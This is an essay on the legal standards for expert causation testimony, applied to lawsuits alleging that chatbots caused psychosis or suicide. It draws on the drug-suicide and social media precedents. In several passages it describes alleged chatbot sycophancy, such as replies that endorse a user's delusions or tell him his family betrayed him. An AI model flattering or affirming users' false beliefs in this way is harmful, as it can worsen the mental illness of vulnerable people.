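An expert can describe a sound method and then draw a conclusion that it does not support. The Court addressed this problem in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Court upheld the exclusion of their opinions, reasoning that an expert's own assurance is not enough to connect data to a conclusion and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between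 the data and the opinion proffered."

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tire analyst who had inspected a burst tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court held that judges must screen experts who rely on experience as well as those who rely on science. Any expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as a practitioner in the field. Judges must therefore also screen a psychiatrist whose testimony rests on clinical judgment rather than laboratory science.

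Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has incorporated these decisions since 2000. Under the current text, printed in the U.S. Code as *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case.

Many judges did not enforce all of this. When a defendant objected that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, they often answered that the objection went to the weight of the testimony, which the jury decides. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), the drafting committee's reporter, describes how the committee set out to correct them. Since December 1, 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each requirement. The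 burden was not new, but it had been stated in a footnote to *Daubert* and a committee note, not in the rule itself. Plaintiffs' lawyers protested that the change would overturn a presumption that expert testimony is reliable. Capra replies that no such presumption existed and that their protest showed why the amendment was necessary.

The amendment also changed the last requirement. It used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the method, and it now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application. The committee wanted judges to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. It was mainly concerned with forensic witnesses in criminal trials, but the change covers every expert. Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of the social media addiction cases, had proposed a similar change while serving on a federal rules committee.

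The judge decides whether an expert's opinion is more likely than not reliable, and the jury decides whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. A judge who finds an opinion reliable must let the jury hear it even if she suspects it is wrong. Two experts who reach opposite conclusions can therefore both testify. If an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study, the jury decides how much that omission matters.

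### California's Sargon test and section 801.1

California's leading case on expert testimony was about lost profits, not medicine. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sued the University of Southern California over a clinical trial. Sargon's expert estimated its lost profits by comparing the company with the industry's six leaders, although it did not resemble them in any relevant way. In 2012, the California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to keep the estimate from the jury.

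Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes an expert opinion if it relies on a type of material that experts may not reasonably use, if the material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The California court borrowed *Joiner*'s idea of an analytical gap and told judges to look for a "leap of logic." It also warned them not to resolve scientific controversies or choose between competing experts, because the goal is to exclude only "clearly invalid and unreliable" opinions. This sounds more lenient than the federal rule as amended in 2023, and the 2012 decision has no counterpart to the amendment's wording on the burden of proof. The practical difference may be small, because the court relied heavily on the same federal decisions.

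California also keeps the older general acceptance test for new scientific techniques, and several other states, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, use versions of it for novel scientific evidence. In these states, a chatbot company could object that "AI psychosis," an unofficial label for delusions that appear or grow during heavy chatbot use, is not an accepted diagnosis. The plaintiff could answer that the test applies to the expert's method, and that psychiatrists and epidemiologists have long accepted the methods for diagnosing psychosis and studying its causes.

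A newer California statute, Evidence Code *Section 801.1* (2024), restricts experts for the defense. Since January 1, 2024, a defense expert may offer an alternative medical cause only if the expert can say that it, too, exists to a "reasonable medical probability," meaning more likely than not. The legislature was responding to *Kline v. Zimmer* (2022), in which an appeals court held that only the party with the burden of proof must meet that standard. Under that ruling, a defendant's doctor could suggest causes that were merely possible. Daily Journal's *Evidence Code 801.1*, written from the plaintiffs' side, argues that jurors might give such a suggestion the same weight as a plaintiff's expert opinion that met the stricter standard. Arnold & Porter's *California Evidence Code 801.1* (2023), a law firm note, warns that the section may help plaintiffs keep out opinions about alternative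 causes.

This could affect chatbot cases considerably, because the defense will often point to depression, drugs or a breakup. An expert who thinks only that a breakup might have led to a user's suicide could not present it as an alternative cause. But under an exception in the section, the same expert may testify that the plaintiff's explanation fails to reach a reasonable probability and explain why, which could bring much of the same history before the jury. The parties may also dispute whether a suicide is a matter of "medical causation" at all. Even an alternative cause that meets the standard does not rule out the chatbot as a cause, since a death can have several but-for causes.

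### One set of facts in two courts

These differences may matter in the lawsuits over the Soelberg deaths. The suit over Suzanne Adams's killing belongs to the coordinated California proceeding, which Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The suit over her son's suicide is in federal court in San Francisco. If the plaintiffs offered the same psychiatrist in both, Schulman would apply the Sargon test and the federal judge would apply Rule 702. Neither ruling would bind the other judge, so one jury might hear the psychiatrist and the other might not.

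The restriction on defense experts may also apply in only one of the two courts. Federal judges ordinarily use federal rules of evidence even when state law governs the claim. OpenAI's experts might therefore be able to raise merely possible causes in the federal case, unless the judge treats section 801.1 as part of California's law on causation and not just as a rule of evidence.

Federal courts also differ from one another. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held in *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup, that experts on causation did not need a study showing a doubled risk. A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 overrode *Hardeman* on a different point. Federal judges in California will look to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, including in the Gemini suits, but a federal judge in Florida does not have to. Three suits over the Florida State University shooting are pending there,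 according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A company that moves a case from state to federal court, as happened with the 13-year-old Gemini user's suit, changes both the judge and the rules for experts.

### The Reference Manual and the Bradford Hill viewpoints

Few judges have scientific training, and many consult the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a nonbinding handbook that the Academies publish with the federal courts' research agency. The fourth edition adds chapters on computer science and artificial intelligence, according to Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*.

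According to the fourth edition, population studies cannot prove general causation by deduction, but they can justify inferring that an agent causes a disease, and that inference is sometimes very strong. In the previous edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) wrote that epidemiology focuses on general rather than specific causation. Michael Green also co-wrote the new chapter, which carries over much of the old one, according to *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a critical post on Schachtman Law, a blog that favors the defense.

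The fourth edition divides the study of toxic substances among three disciplines. Exposure scientists estimate the dose a person received. Toxicologists use animals and cells to learn what a given dose does and how. Epidemiologists compare groups of people, usually without controlling who is exposed. Chatbot cases have rough equivalents. Chat logs record the exposure, experiments can show how particular replies affect people, and surveys and health records allow comparisons between groups.

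When a population study finds an association, experts commonly judge whether it is causal using considerations from a 1965 paper by the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. Courts call them criteria or factors, but Hill called them viewpoints, which better describes how experts use them. He listed nine, and the manual lists eight, omitting analogy. The chatbot examples in the table are hypothetical.

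| Viewpoint | What the expert considers | Supporting evidence in a chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large the relative risk is | Heavy users develop psychosis at five times the rate of comparable people, not 1.2 times |
| Consistency | Whether different researchers find the association in different populations | Studies of American students and Danish patients agree |
| Specificity | Whether the exposure is linked to one disease or to many | Heavy use is linked to delusions but not to unrelated illnesses |
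| Timing | Whether the exposure came before the disease | Heavy use began before the first delusion |
| Dose and response | Whether more exposure brings more disease | Risk rises with hours of use |
| Plausibility | Whether existing science offers a believable mechanism | Constant agreement could strengthen a false belief |
| Coherence | Whether a causal effect fits what else scientists know about the disease | Trends in hospital admissions are compatible with the claimed effect |
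| Experiment | Whether removing the exposure reduces the disease | Fewer users become delusional after a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic |
| Analogy | Whether a similar exposure causes a similar disease | A person can adopt the delusions of a close companion |

Timing is the only one of Bradford Hill's viewpoints that must be satisfied, because a cause cannot follow its effect. Most epidemiologists give specificity little weight, since smoking and many other hazards cause several diseases. The viewpoints are for judging whether a known association is causal. If no study has shown that heavy chatbot users become psychotic more often than comparable people, an expert cannot apply them. An expert who has only individual cases needs another method.

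### The dispute over weighing the evidence

One such method, called weight of the evidence, combines several kinds of evidence, none of which would prove causation alone. The leading case in its favor is *Milward v. Acuity*, from 2011. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with benzene, developed a form of leukemia too rare for population studies to reveal much about its cause. Martyn Smith, a toxicologist, concluded that benzene could cause it, based on benzene's known link to related leukemias, its effects on cells and the limited population data. The trial judge found each line of evidence inadequate and excluded Smith's opinion. The federal appeals court for most of New England reversed, holding that the judge should have considered whether the lines of evidence together supported the opinion. Milward still lost, because the courts later excluded his expert on specific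 causation.

Critics object that an expert who weighs evidence without a stated procedure can reach any conclusion. Schachtman Law calls Smith's testimony on epidemiology methodologically muddled. The objection is serious, and stricter courts have responded by asking experts to show how they weighed the evidence. In 2017 another federal appeals court excluded an expert who linked the antidepressant Zoloft to birth defects, insisting on "a scientific method of weighting that is used and explained." Schachtman Law praises Judge Nancy Rosenstengel for holding four days of hearings before rejecting a statistician's analysis in a 97-page decision.

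The acetaminophen appeal falls between these positions. In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (Calabresi, 2026), decided on July 13, the appeals court restored three of the five experts whom Cote had excluded. The court decided only how closely a trial judge may examine an expert who uses an accepted method on a question that still divides scientists, not whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD.

The main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He had applied the Bradford Hill viewpoints to autism and ADHD together, using studies of symptoms as well as of diagnosed patients. Cote thought this hid the weakness of the evidence on each disorder. Calabresi replied that other scientists had done the same outside court. Cote had also criticized Baccarelli for inferring a dose effect from studies that recorded only days of use, and for judging an association strong enough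 when most relative risks were between 1 and 2. The appeals court found that on both points she had demanded more than epidemiologists demand of one another.

The court took a similar approach to cherry-picking, which means citing favorable studies and ignoring the rest. Two studies had compared siblings to see whether genes explained the association. One found that a link with ADHD symptoms remained, while a later one found no remaining link with ADHD diagnoses. Baccarelli addressed the second result, arguing that sibling comparisons can understate a real effect, a limitation the later study acknowledged. In the court's view, an expert who gives a scientifically plausible reason for preferring one study to another has not cherry-picked.

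Two of the exclusions stood. Robert Cabrera had found that every viewpoint except specificity supported causation, but he never explained how much weight he gave each, so a juror who disagreed with him about one could not tell whether his conclusion still held. Stan Louie testified that 28 days of use doubled the risk. But the studies he cited had compared women who took no acetaminophen with women who took it for anywhere from about 28 to 280 days, so the doubling was an average for all the women who took it. A chatbot expert could easily make the same mistake by finding that people who use a chatbot for more than two hours a day have twice the usual risk, then concluding that two hours a day is enough to double it.

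Before the decision, National Law Review's *Don't Undermine Daubert* (2026) had argued that the court should affirm Cote to uphold the text of Rule 702. The judges examined each expert's reasoning and upheld two exclusions, so the reversal does not bring back the habit of leaving everything to the jury. But it limits what a trial judge may do when competent scientists disagree. Federal judges outside New York, Connecticut and Vermont are free to take a stricter view. The decision would help chatbot plaintiffs most if researchers studied psychosis and suicidal thoughts together, or measured delusional symptoms instead of diagnoses, because it allows such evidence where scientists themselves rely on it.

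### A psychiatrist who says chatbots can cause psychosis

Suppose a psychiatrist has treated twelve patients who became delusional during months of heavy chatbot use. She has also read the published case reports and several surveys of users. The plaintiffs want her to testify that chatbots can cause psychosis in previously healthy people.

A clinician's qualifications to diagnose psychosis would be hard to dispute, but general causation is largely a question about populations. She need not have conducted her own studies, but she must be able to evaluate other people's. In the acetaminophen litigation, Eric Hollander, a psychiatrist whose testimony the appeals court restored, mainly explained how autism and ADHD overlap, while Andrea Baccarelli presented the main epidemiological analysis. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases may want to divide the testimony in the same way.

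The judge would then ask which kinds of chatbot replies and which forms of psychosis the expert's opinion covers, and whether it matches the alleged defect, such as sycophancy.

The twelve patients present a harder problem. Some heavy users will become psychotic by coincidence, and clinicians see the people who fell ill but not the many who did not. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code, judges should consider whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, which here include cannabis, stimulants, lack of sleep, bipolar disorder and a first episode of schizophrenia, which often begins in early adulthood. She need not rule out every possibility, but she must address the obvious ones. She would also have to show from chat logs or interviews that heavy use came before the first symptoms, since becoming delusional may itself lead people to turn to a chatbot.

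An expert who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. The judge would want to know how she chose the twelve patients, whether she looked for cases that contradicted her view, and whether she would defend the same claim at a medical conference. Judges also consider whether an expert formed an opinion through independent research or only for a lawsuit. Having published her observations before any lawyer called her would help, but would not by itself make the opinion reliable.

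Even if an expert's observations are sound, they may not support her opinion as she has worded it. Patients whose delusions grew as a chatbot endorsed them are better evidence that chatbots can worsen psychosis than that they can produce it in healthy people. Under the amended Rule 702, a judge could admit the opinion that chatbots can worsen psychosis and exclude the opinion that they can produce it. A California judge could do the same by finding that the second opinion rests on a leap of logic. The first opinion would still support an aggravation claim by a plaintiff who was already ill, but would be of little use to one who claims to have had no earlier symptoms.

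## Earlier lawsuits that blamed drugs for suicide

Families sued the makers of the SSRI antidepressants Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil, and later the maker of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, and psychiatrists testified that the drugs had driven people to suicide. These suits are the closest precedents for the chatbot cases, because the alleged harm is the same and the person who died was often already ill. Depression itself can lead to suicide, so some patients would kill themselves even if their antidepressant were harmless. The families had to separate the drug's effect from the illness's, first for patients in general and then for the patient who died.

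In the antidepressant cases, the plaintiffs' experts usually proposed akathisia as the link between the drug and suicide. Akathisia is a severe restlessness, sometimes a side effect of psychiatric drugs, in which a person cannot sit still. On this theory, a few patients find it so unbearable that they kill themselves to escape it.

### Tobin and the healthy volunteers

Donald Schell killed his wife, daughter and granddaughter and then himself while taking Paxil. His relatives sued, and *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham* went to a federal jury in Wyoming in 2001. Their main expert on general causation was David Healy, a psychiatrist who worked in Wales. *SmithKline Beecham Corporation's Memorandum in Support of the Motion to Exclude* (Glanville, Halpern and Bennes) asked the court to exclude or limit his testimony, but he did testify. According to the website of Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm,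 he said that SSRIs could make one in four healthy volunteers agitated, and some of them suicidal. The family's lawyers also used company records of tests in which more than 2,000 healthy volunteers took Paxil or a placebo. Hundreds had bad reactions, from insomnia to attempted suicide, that company doctors rated as possibly, probably or definitely due to Paxil.

These tests were valuable because depression cannot easily explain a reaction in a healthy volunteer. But insomnia in a volunteer does not show that a drug can cause suicide, and a doctor's rating of one volunteer's reaction is weaker evidence than a comparison with the placebo group.

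The jury found both general causation, that Paxil can lead some people to kill themselves or others, and specific causation, that the drug had legally caused the four deaths in the Schell family, according to *Causality and collateral estoppel* (2003). It awarded $8 million and assigned 80 percent of the fault to the company and 20 percent to Schell, according to ABC News' *Jury*. A family in Utah then asked another federal court to treat the verdict as settling what Paxil can do. That court refused, reasoning that scientists were still debating the question and that one jury should not decide it for the whole country, according to HarrisMartin's *Utah Federal Court Declines to Apply Collateral Estoppel to Paxil Suicide Case*. Courts could likewise refuse to treat a first verdict against a chatbot company as settling general causation in later cases.

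### Miller and the evidence from stopping and restarting a drug

Matthew Miller was 13 when he died by suicide in 1997 while taking Zoloft. Healy was his parents' expert on both general and specific causation. The judge appointed an epidemiologist and a psychiatrist as independent experts, and the Tenth Circuit (2004) later described their task as assessing Healy's reasoning on both questions. In *Miller v. Pfizer, Inc.*, Judge Vratil (2002) relied heavily on their report and excluded his testimony on both.

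One of Healy's main pieces of evidence was his own experiment. About 20 healthy people from his hospital department took Zoloft and another antidepressant for 15 days each, with a two-week break between them. Two became suicidal on Zoloft and none on the other drug. But nobody took a placebo, the volunteers had a fair idea of what Healy expected, and one of the two had lost her grandmother during the study. The independent experts thought the group was too small to show a statistically significant risk.

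Healy also calculated from Pfizer's trials that Zoloft multiplied the risk of suicidal acts by 2.19. There were 23 acts among 6,549 patients on Zoloft and 3 among 1,042 on placebo, so the rate on Zoloft was about 1.2 times the rate on placebo. Healy got the higher figure by correcting for how long patients had been treated, and neither the independent experts nor Pfizer's could reproduce it.

Third, he relied on two reports of patients who became suicidal on Prozac. The stronger one, by the psychiatrists Anthony Rothschild and Carol Locke, described dechallenge (stopping the drug to see whether the symptom fades) and rechallenge (resuming it to see whether the symptom returns). Three patients who had made serious suicide attempts on Prozac took it again. All three developed severe akathisia, which they said made them feel suicidal and had led to their earlier attempts. Their suicidal feelings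 faded when they stopped Prozac or took a medicine for the akathisia.

Such a report is better than an ordinary case report because it compares the same patients on and off the drug. A long history of depression cannot by itself explain why someone gets worse each time the drug is restarted. But the court's psychiatrist pointed out that suicidal feelings can also come and go from week to week on their own, and that some of these swings will match the drug by coincidence. Rothschild and Locke had seen only three such cases among 1,500 patients. Vratil held that a few reports of this kind could not establish that Zoloft causes suicide.

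She also noted that Rothschild and Locke had later denied showing that Prozac causes suicide. They considered akathisia one of several factors behind the attempts. Their view weakened Healy's position less than she supposed, because if the attempts would not have happened without the side effect, it was a but-for cause even though other factors contributed.

The more serious flaw was that Healy had mostly studied akathisia rather than suicide. He applied causal criteria much like Bradford Hill's viewpoints to the link between SSRIs and akathisia, then assumed that akathisia leads to suicide. The independent experts said he should have tested the link between the drug and suicide directly. Vratil agreed, although she rejected Pfizer's argument that only a doubled risk could show causation.

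On specific causation, Healy said that nothing else in Matthew's life could explain his death. But Matthew had told his psychiatrist before taking Zoloft that he had thought about killing himself, and one of his best friends had moved away the day before Matthew died. Healy also treated suicide at that age as extremely rare, although it was the fourth leading cause of death among children aged 10 to 14. Without Healy the parents had no case, and the appeals court upheld the judgment for Pfizer in 2004, according to *Daubert and Suicide Risk of Antidepressants in Children* (2005). In *Cloud v. Pfizer Inc* (2001), a Zoloft suit in Arizona's federal district court, a widow had already lost after the judge excluded her expert.

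### What the FDA found in pooled trials

Better evidence came in 2004 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. Drug companies test a new drug by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo. The two groups are equally ill on average, so the illness is unlikely to explain a difference between them. A single trial is too small to reveal a rare harm, but the FDA could combine the results of many trials, a method called meta-analysis.

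The FDA's 2004 analysis covered short trials of nine antidepressants in children and adolescents. Its 2008 analysis covered eleven antiepileptic drugs, which doctors also prescribe for pain and psychiatric disorders. The number of suicides in the 2008 analysis comes from Saris's Neurontin ruling, discussed below. The other figures in the table come from *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* and Psychiatric News' *FDA Committees Advise Against Black-Box Warning on Antiepileptics*.

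| Analysis | Trials and patients | Suicidal thoughts or behavior | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants in young people (2004) | 24 trials, 4,400 patients | About 4% on the drugs, 2% on placebo | None |
| Antiepileptic drugs (2008) | 199 trials, 27,863 patients on the drugs and 16,029 on placebo | 0.37% on the drugs, 0.22% on placebo | 4 on the drugs, none on placebo |

Both results were strong enough for the FDA to require warnings, but they fall just short of proving specific causation. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a relative risk of 2, which gives a probability of causation of 50 percent. The FDA's estimate for the antiepileptic drugs was an odds ratio of 1.80, which is nearly the same as a relative risk when the harm is rare and gives a probability of 44 percent.

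### Suicidal thoughts and completed suicides

The FDA counted "suicidality," which combines suicidal thoughts, preparations, attempts and deaths. Nearly all of the events were nonfatal. *Twice the risk of suicide when taking antiepileptics* (Hill, 2008) reports 105 cases of suicidal symptoms and 4 suicides on antiepileptic drugs in the first version of the FDA's analysis, compared with 35 cases and no suicides on placebo. The consumer guide *Worst Pills, Best Pills* notes that four deaths were too few to be statistically significant.

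Researchers use the broader measure because suicide is rare. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* gives the average international rate as 13 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about two people would die by suicide in a two-month trial of 100,000. Depressed patients are at much higher risk, but trials usually exclude those who are acutely suicidal. The absence of deaths among 4,400 young people is therefore only weak evidence for or against the claim that the drugs cause suicide.

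A wrongful death plaintiff has to argue that whatever increases suicidal thoughts also increases suicides. This is plausible, since people usually think about suicide before attempting it, but studies sometimes find an increase in one suicidal outcome and not another. When Paxil's maker, by then called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), reanalyzed its trials in depressed adults in 2006, it found more suicide attempts on Paxil but no significant difference in suicidal thoughts. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of studies without random assignment, found 35 percent more attempts among young people on antidepressants but no significant effect on completed suicide. In those studies, sicker patients may have been more likely to get the drugs.

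Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, two surviving plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, allege suicidal thoughts, so a study that measured such thoughts would match their injury. The families of people who died would also have to show that the study's findings extend to deaths by suicide.

### The Neurontin ruling

The 2008 analysis soon became evidence in federal lawsuits over suicides and suicide attempts by more than a hundred people who had taken Neurontin. Judge Patti Saris had to decide only whether the plaintiffs' experts on general causation could testify (*In Re Neurontin Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products Liability Litigation*, 2009).

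The plaintiffs had very little evidence on Neurontin itself. Only three of its 49 trials recorded any suicidal event, and these were suicidal thoughts in two patients on Neurontin and one on placebo. The odds ratio was 1.57, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 47.66. The data were therefore consistent with anything from an 88% reduction in the odds to a nearly 48-fold increase.

Pfizer's statistician, Robert Gibbons, argued that two other drugs had produced the FDA's result. Those two drugs accounted for 38 percent of the data but 61 percent of the suicidal events, and the remaining nine drugs showed no significant increase. Sander Greenland, one of the epidemiologists who criticized the probability formula, responded for the plaintiffs that the Neurontin trials had been too small and their patients too healthy. He calculated that the trials would have missed a doubled risk more than 90 percent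 of the time.

Saris called Gibbons's critique powerful but left it for the jury to weigh. She relied on the randomized design of the trials and on a vote by the FDA's outside advisers. The advisers had heard the same objection from Pfizer and still voted 18 to 3 that the finding applied to all eleven drugs. An FDA warning alone would not have been enough, because the agency may act on less proof than a plaintiff needs.

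The plaintiffs also had to explain how Neurontin could lead to suicide. Their experts said it increases a brain chemical called GABA, more GABA reduces serotonin, and low serotonin can bring on depression and suicidal behavior. Scientists broadly accepted the last step but disputed whether Neurontin lowers serotonin in people. Saris found enough support for the plaintiffs' explanation in published research and company documents to let a jury decide.

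Evidence from stopping and restarting the drug was secondary. One expert found 45 cases in the trials of symptoms fading after a patient stopped Neurontin. The reports rated 24 of them as probably or definitely due to the drug, but none of the 24 involved suicidal behavior. The strongest case involved a 36-year-old man who became severely depressed and suicidal on Neurontin and recovered after stopping it. When he resumed it about five months later, the depression returned within four days. The pooled trials could not add to these cases because the FDA had not counted events long after treatment ended. An FDA official told the advisers that the agency had no information on whether the risk persists, according to the *Drug Advisory Committee Meeting Excerpt*.

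Saris allowed all three experts to testify and left specific causation to be decided at each trial. The first trial concerned the death of Susan Bulger. Pfizer planned to point to her past drug use and suicide attempts, according to *First Neurontin Trial to Start Monday*, a law firm's blog post. Courts continued to exclude experts who lacked controlled data. In *Rimbert*, a Prozac case from the same year, the judge excluded an expert whose studies had no comparison group and so could not separate the drug's effect from the course of depression, as Bexis (2009) reports on a blog that favors the defense.

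### Dolin and the same drug nine years after Tobin

Stewart Dolin, a 57-year-old lawyer with depression and anxiety, died by suicide in July 2010, six days after he started taking a generic version of Paxil. His widow sued GSK, which controlled the drug's label. Healy was again an expert on general causation, and this time he could use results from randomized trials.

According to the trial judge's ruling in *Dolin v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation, et al* (Hart, 2017), the jury heard that a GSK analysis had found depressed patients on Paxil 6.7 times as likely to engage in suicidal behavior as patients on placebo. It also heard that an FDA analysis had found 2.76 times the risk in adults. Taken at face value, those figures give probabilities of causation of 85 and 64 percent. But the 6.7 ratio was based on 11 suicide attempts among 3,455 patients on Paxil and one among 1,978 on placebo,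 so one more attempt on placebo would have roughly halved it. The oldest of the 11 patients who attempted suicide on Paxil was 51, younger than Dolin.

The FDA had discounted its own figure for Paxil because it had examined many drugs, and a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance. Across all antidepressants, it found more suicidal behavior in adults under 25, no clear effect between 25 and 64, and less in older people. Pooling the drugs therefore weakened the Dolins' case, though it had helped the Neurontin plaintiffs, whose drug showed no significant risk on its own.

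The jury also learned that GSK's original application had counted two suicides as placebo deaths, although both patients had died before treatment began. With those removed, there were 5 suicides among 2,963 patients on Paxil and none among 554 on placebo. At the Paxil group's rate, only about one suicide would be expected among 554 patients, so finding none proves little about whether Paxil raised the risk. The correction was better evidence of how GSK had handled its data.

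On specific causation, the psychiatrist Joseph Glenmullen considered 13 possible causes of Dolin's death and concluded that the drug had produced fatal akathisia. Witnesses supported him. Dolin's therapist had never seen him as anxious as he was the evening before he died, and a bystander saw him pacing shortly before his death. The defense expert, Anthony Rothschild, who had co-written the Prozac report that Healy used in *Miller*, blamed Dolin's anxiety, possible major depression and troubles at work. GSK also showed that Dolin had taken Paxil before without incident, a kind of rechallenge that favored the defense. The jury still awarded $3 million, and Hart upheld the verdict, though he accepted that the evidence could have supported either side.

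An appeals court reversed in *Wendy B. Dolin v. GlaxoSmithKline LLC* (Hamilton, 2018), holding that federal law barred the claim because the FDA had refused to let GSK warn of a Paxil-specific risk in older adults. The court did not decide whether the evidence of causation was sufficient. A chatbot company could not easily use this defense, since no federal agency approves a chatbot's warnings as the FDA approves a drug's label.

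### Applying the drug cases to chatbots

Chatbot plaintiffs lack a source of evidence that existed in the drug cases. Federal law requires a company to run extensive clinical trials before selling a new drug. The trials of the drugs in the earlier lawsuits mainly tested whether they worked, but they left records that the FDA could search years later for suicidal behavior. A chatbot company can release a new model without any such trial. Its internal tests could partly fill the gap if the company gave different versions to randomly chosen users and recorded signs of distress.

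A drug also has a fixed strength. An expert could tell the *Dolin* jury that the prescription was for 10 milligrams a day. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are hours of use or the number of messages, but these leave out what the chatbot wrote.

A drug's composition also stays the same. The generic pills that Dolin took in 2010 had the same active ingredient as the Paxil in trials from the 1980s, so the old results still applied. A company may change a chatbot's behavior many times in a year, and a study of a later model may reveal little about GPT-4o as it was in April 2025. In *Neurontin*, Saris allowed experts to reason from related drugs once they had shown that the drugs were alike in the relevant way. A chatbot expert could similarly pool several versions by showing that all of them had the alleged defect, such as sycophancy. The defense could argue, as Gibbons did about drugs,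 that one or two versions account for the whole effect.

The mechanism is in some respects easier to observe with a chatbot than with a drug, because a chatbot acts through words. A jury can read a reply telling a user that his family has betrayed him, but nobody could watch Neurontin change a patient's serotonin. Reading the reply still does not show what it did to the user. It could affect him only through the way he understood it, which depends partly on his illness, whereas a drug enters the blood whatever the patient believes.

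Stopping and restarting is also harder to interpret. Suppose a user's delusions fade after he deletes a chatbot and return when he reinstalls it. The chat log could date these events more precisely than most medical records. But users decide when to reinstall, and someone who is starting to relapse may be more likely to do so. His lawyers would need evidence, perhaps from relatives or a doctor, that he was well on the day he reinstalled it.

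## What the social media addiction cases decided about causation

Most of the courts' limited experience with psychiatric harm from software comes from lawsuits in which young people say that Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok addicted them and damaged their mental health. These suits are the closest tested precedent for the chatbot cases. A California judge has ruled on whether the plaintiffs' experts may testify about general causation, and in March 2026 a jury decided specific causation in one young woman's case.

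The suits belong to two coordinated proceedings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California cases, JCCP 5255, in Los Angeles, and a federal court in Oakland oversees MDL 3047. The proceedings share evidence. The federal court supervised the plaintiffs' discovery from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and at least one of the plaintiffs' experts gave depositions in both proceedings. But Kuhl applies the Sargon test to expert testimony, while the federal court must apply Rule 702.

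### Harm from design and harm from content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post, and much of what teenagers see on Instagram comes from other users. The plaintiffs therefore could not sue Meta simply for showing a girl videos about self-harm. Instead, they blamed the features that kept her watching, such as notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll.

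The companies relied on this legal limit when they asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. They argued, among other things, that the experts had not separated the effect of the features from the effect of the posts. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* ruling of September 22, 2025, Kuhl rejected that argument for three reasons.

Section 230 bars a claim that a company should have removed a post or never shown it, but it does not bar a claim merely because the harm would not have happened without the post. Suppose a boy sleeps four hours a night because each video starts automatically after the last. Without videos he would have gone to bed, so the videos are a but-for cause of his exhaustion, and autoplay may be one too. He can recover if the company designed its product negligently and that design was a substantial factor in his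 harm.

Kuhl also thought the companies had misunderstood what an expert on general causation does. That expert must show that a product can cause a type of harm in the population or some part of it, but need not say it is the only possible cause. An expert on specific causation, and then the jury, must work out how much of one girl's depression came from the feed and how much from the posts. Kuhl compared this to a case in which a worker becomes depressed after an unlawful firing while also going through a divorce. The law relies on jurors to decide how much of the distress the employer caused.

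Her remaining reason is less convincing. In many of the studies, researchers found worse mental health among social media users without regard to what they viewed. Kuhl thought this tended to show that the harm came from features common to all the platforms. But a researcher who does not record content cannot rule it out as the cause. If heavy users see more posts about weight and appearance than others, those posts could account for the whole association. To separate the effects of features from those of content, a researcher would have to show two groups the same posts through different features. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot, one of the plaintiffs' experts, testified that she could not name a study of that kind, mainly because features and content are so intertwined.

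### The research behind the experts' opinions

The psychologist Jean Twenge sorted the research into four kinds. Time series show depression and loneliness rising suddenly among American teenagers in the early 2010s, as social media spread on smartphones. Correlational studies find more depression among teenagers who spend more hours a day on social media. Longitudinal studies follow the same teenagers over time and find that heavier use predicts later depression. In experiments, people randomly assigned to cut back on social media for at least two weeks became less lonely and less depressed.

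Each kind of study makes up for some of the weaknesses of the others. Other things also changed in the early 2010s, and researchers can't tell from a correlation whether the depression or the social media use came first. Longitudinal studies help with the order of events, although a teenager may have early symptoms that nobody has recorded. Random assignment deals best with confounding. But people in these experiments know whether they have given up social media, which may affect how they say they feel, and improving mood over two weeks is very different from preventing a psychiatric disorder.

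The effects in the population studies were also small. The pediatrician Dimitri Christakis cited a government survey of American high school students, in which frequent users of social media had higher rates of three problems. The last column of the table gives the probability of causation, on the generous assumption that social media use explains the entire difference.

| Problem | Increase among frequent users | Probability of causation |
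|---|---|---|
| Persistent sadness | 35% | 26% |
| Seriously considering suicide | 21% | 17% |
| Making a suicide plan | 16% | 14% |

None of these figures comes near the doubled risk that some courts require. Christakis also acknowledged that the survey could not establish causation, because it recorded use and mood at the same time and sad teenagers might turn to social media for comfort. He thought it more likely that social media use and low mood reinforce each other, as when a girl already thinking about self-harm searches for videos about it and the platform then shows her more.

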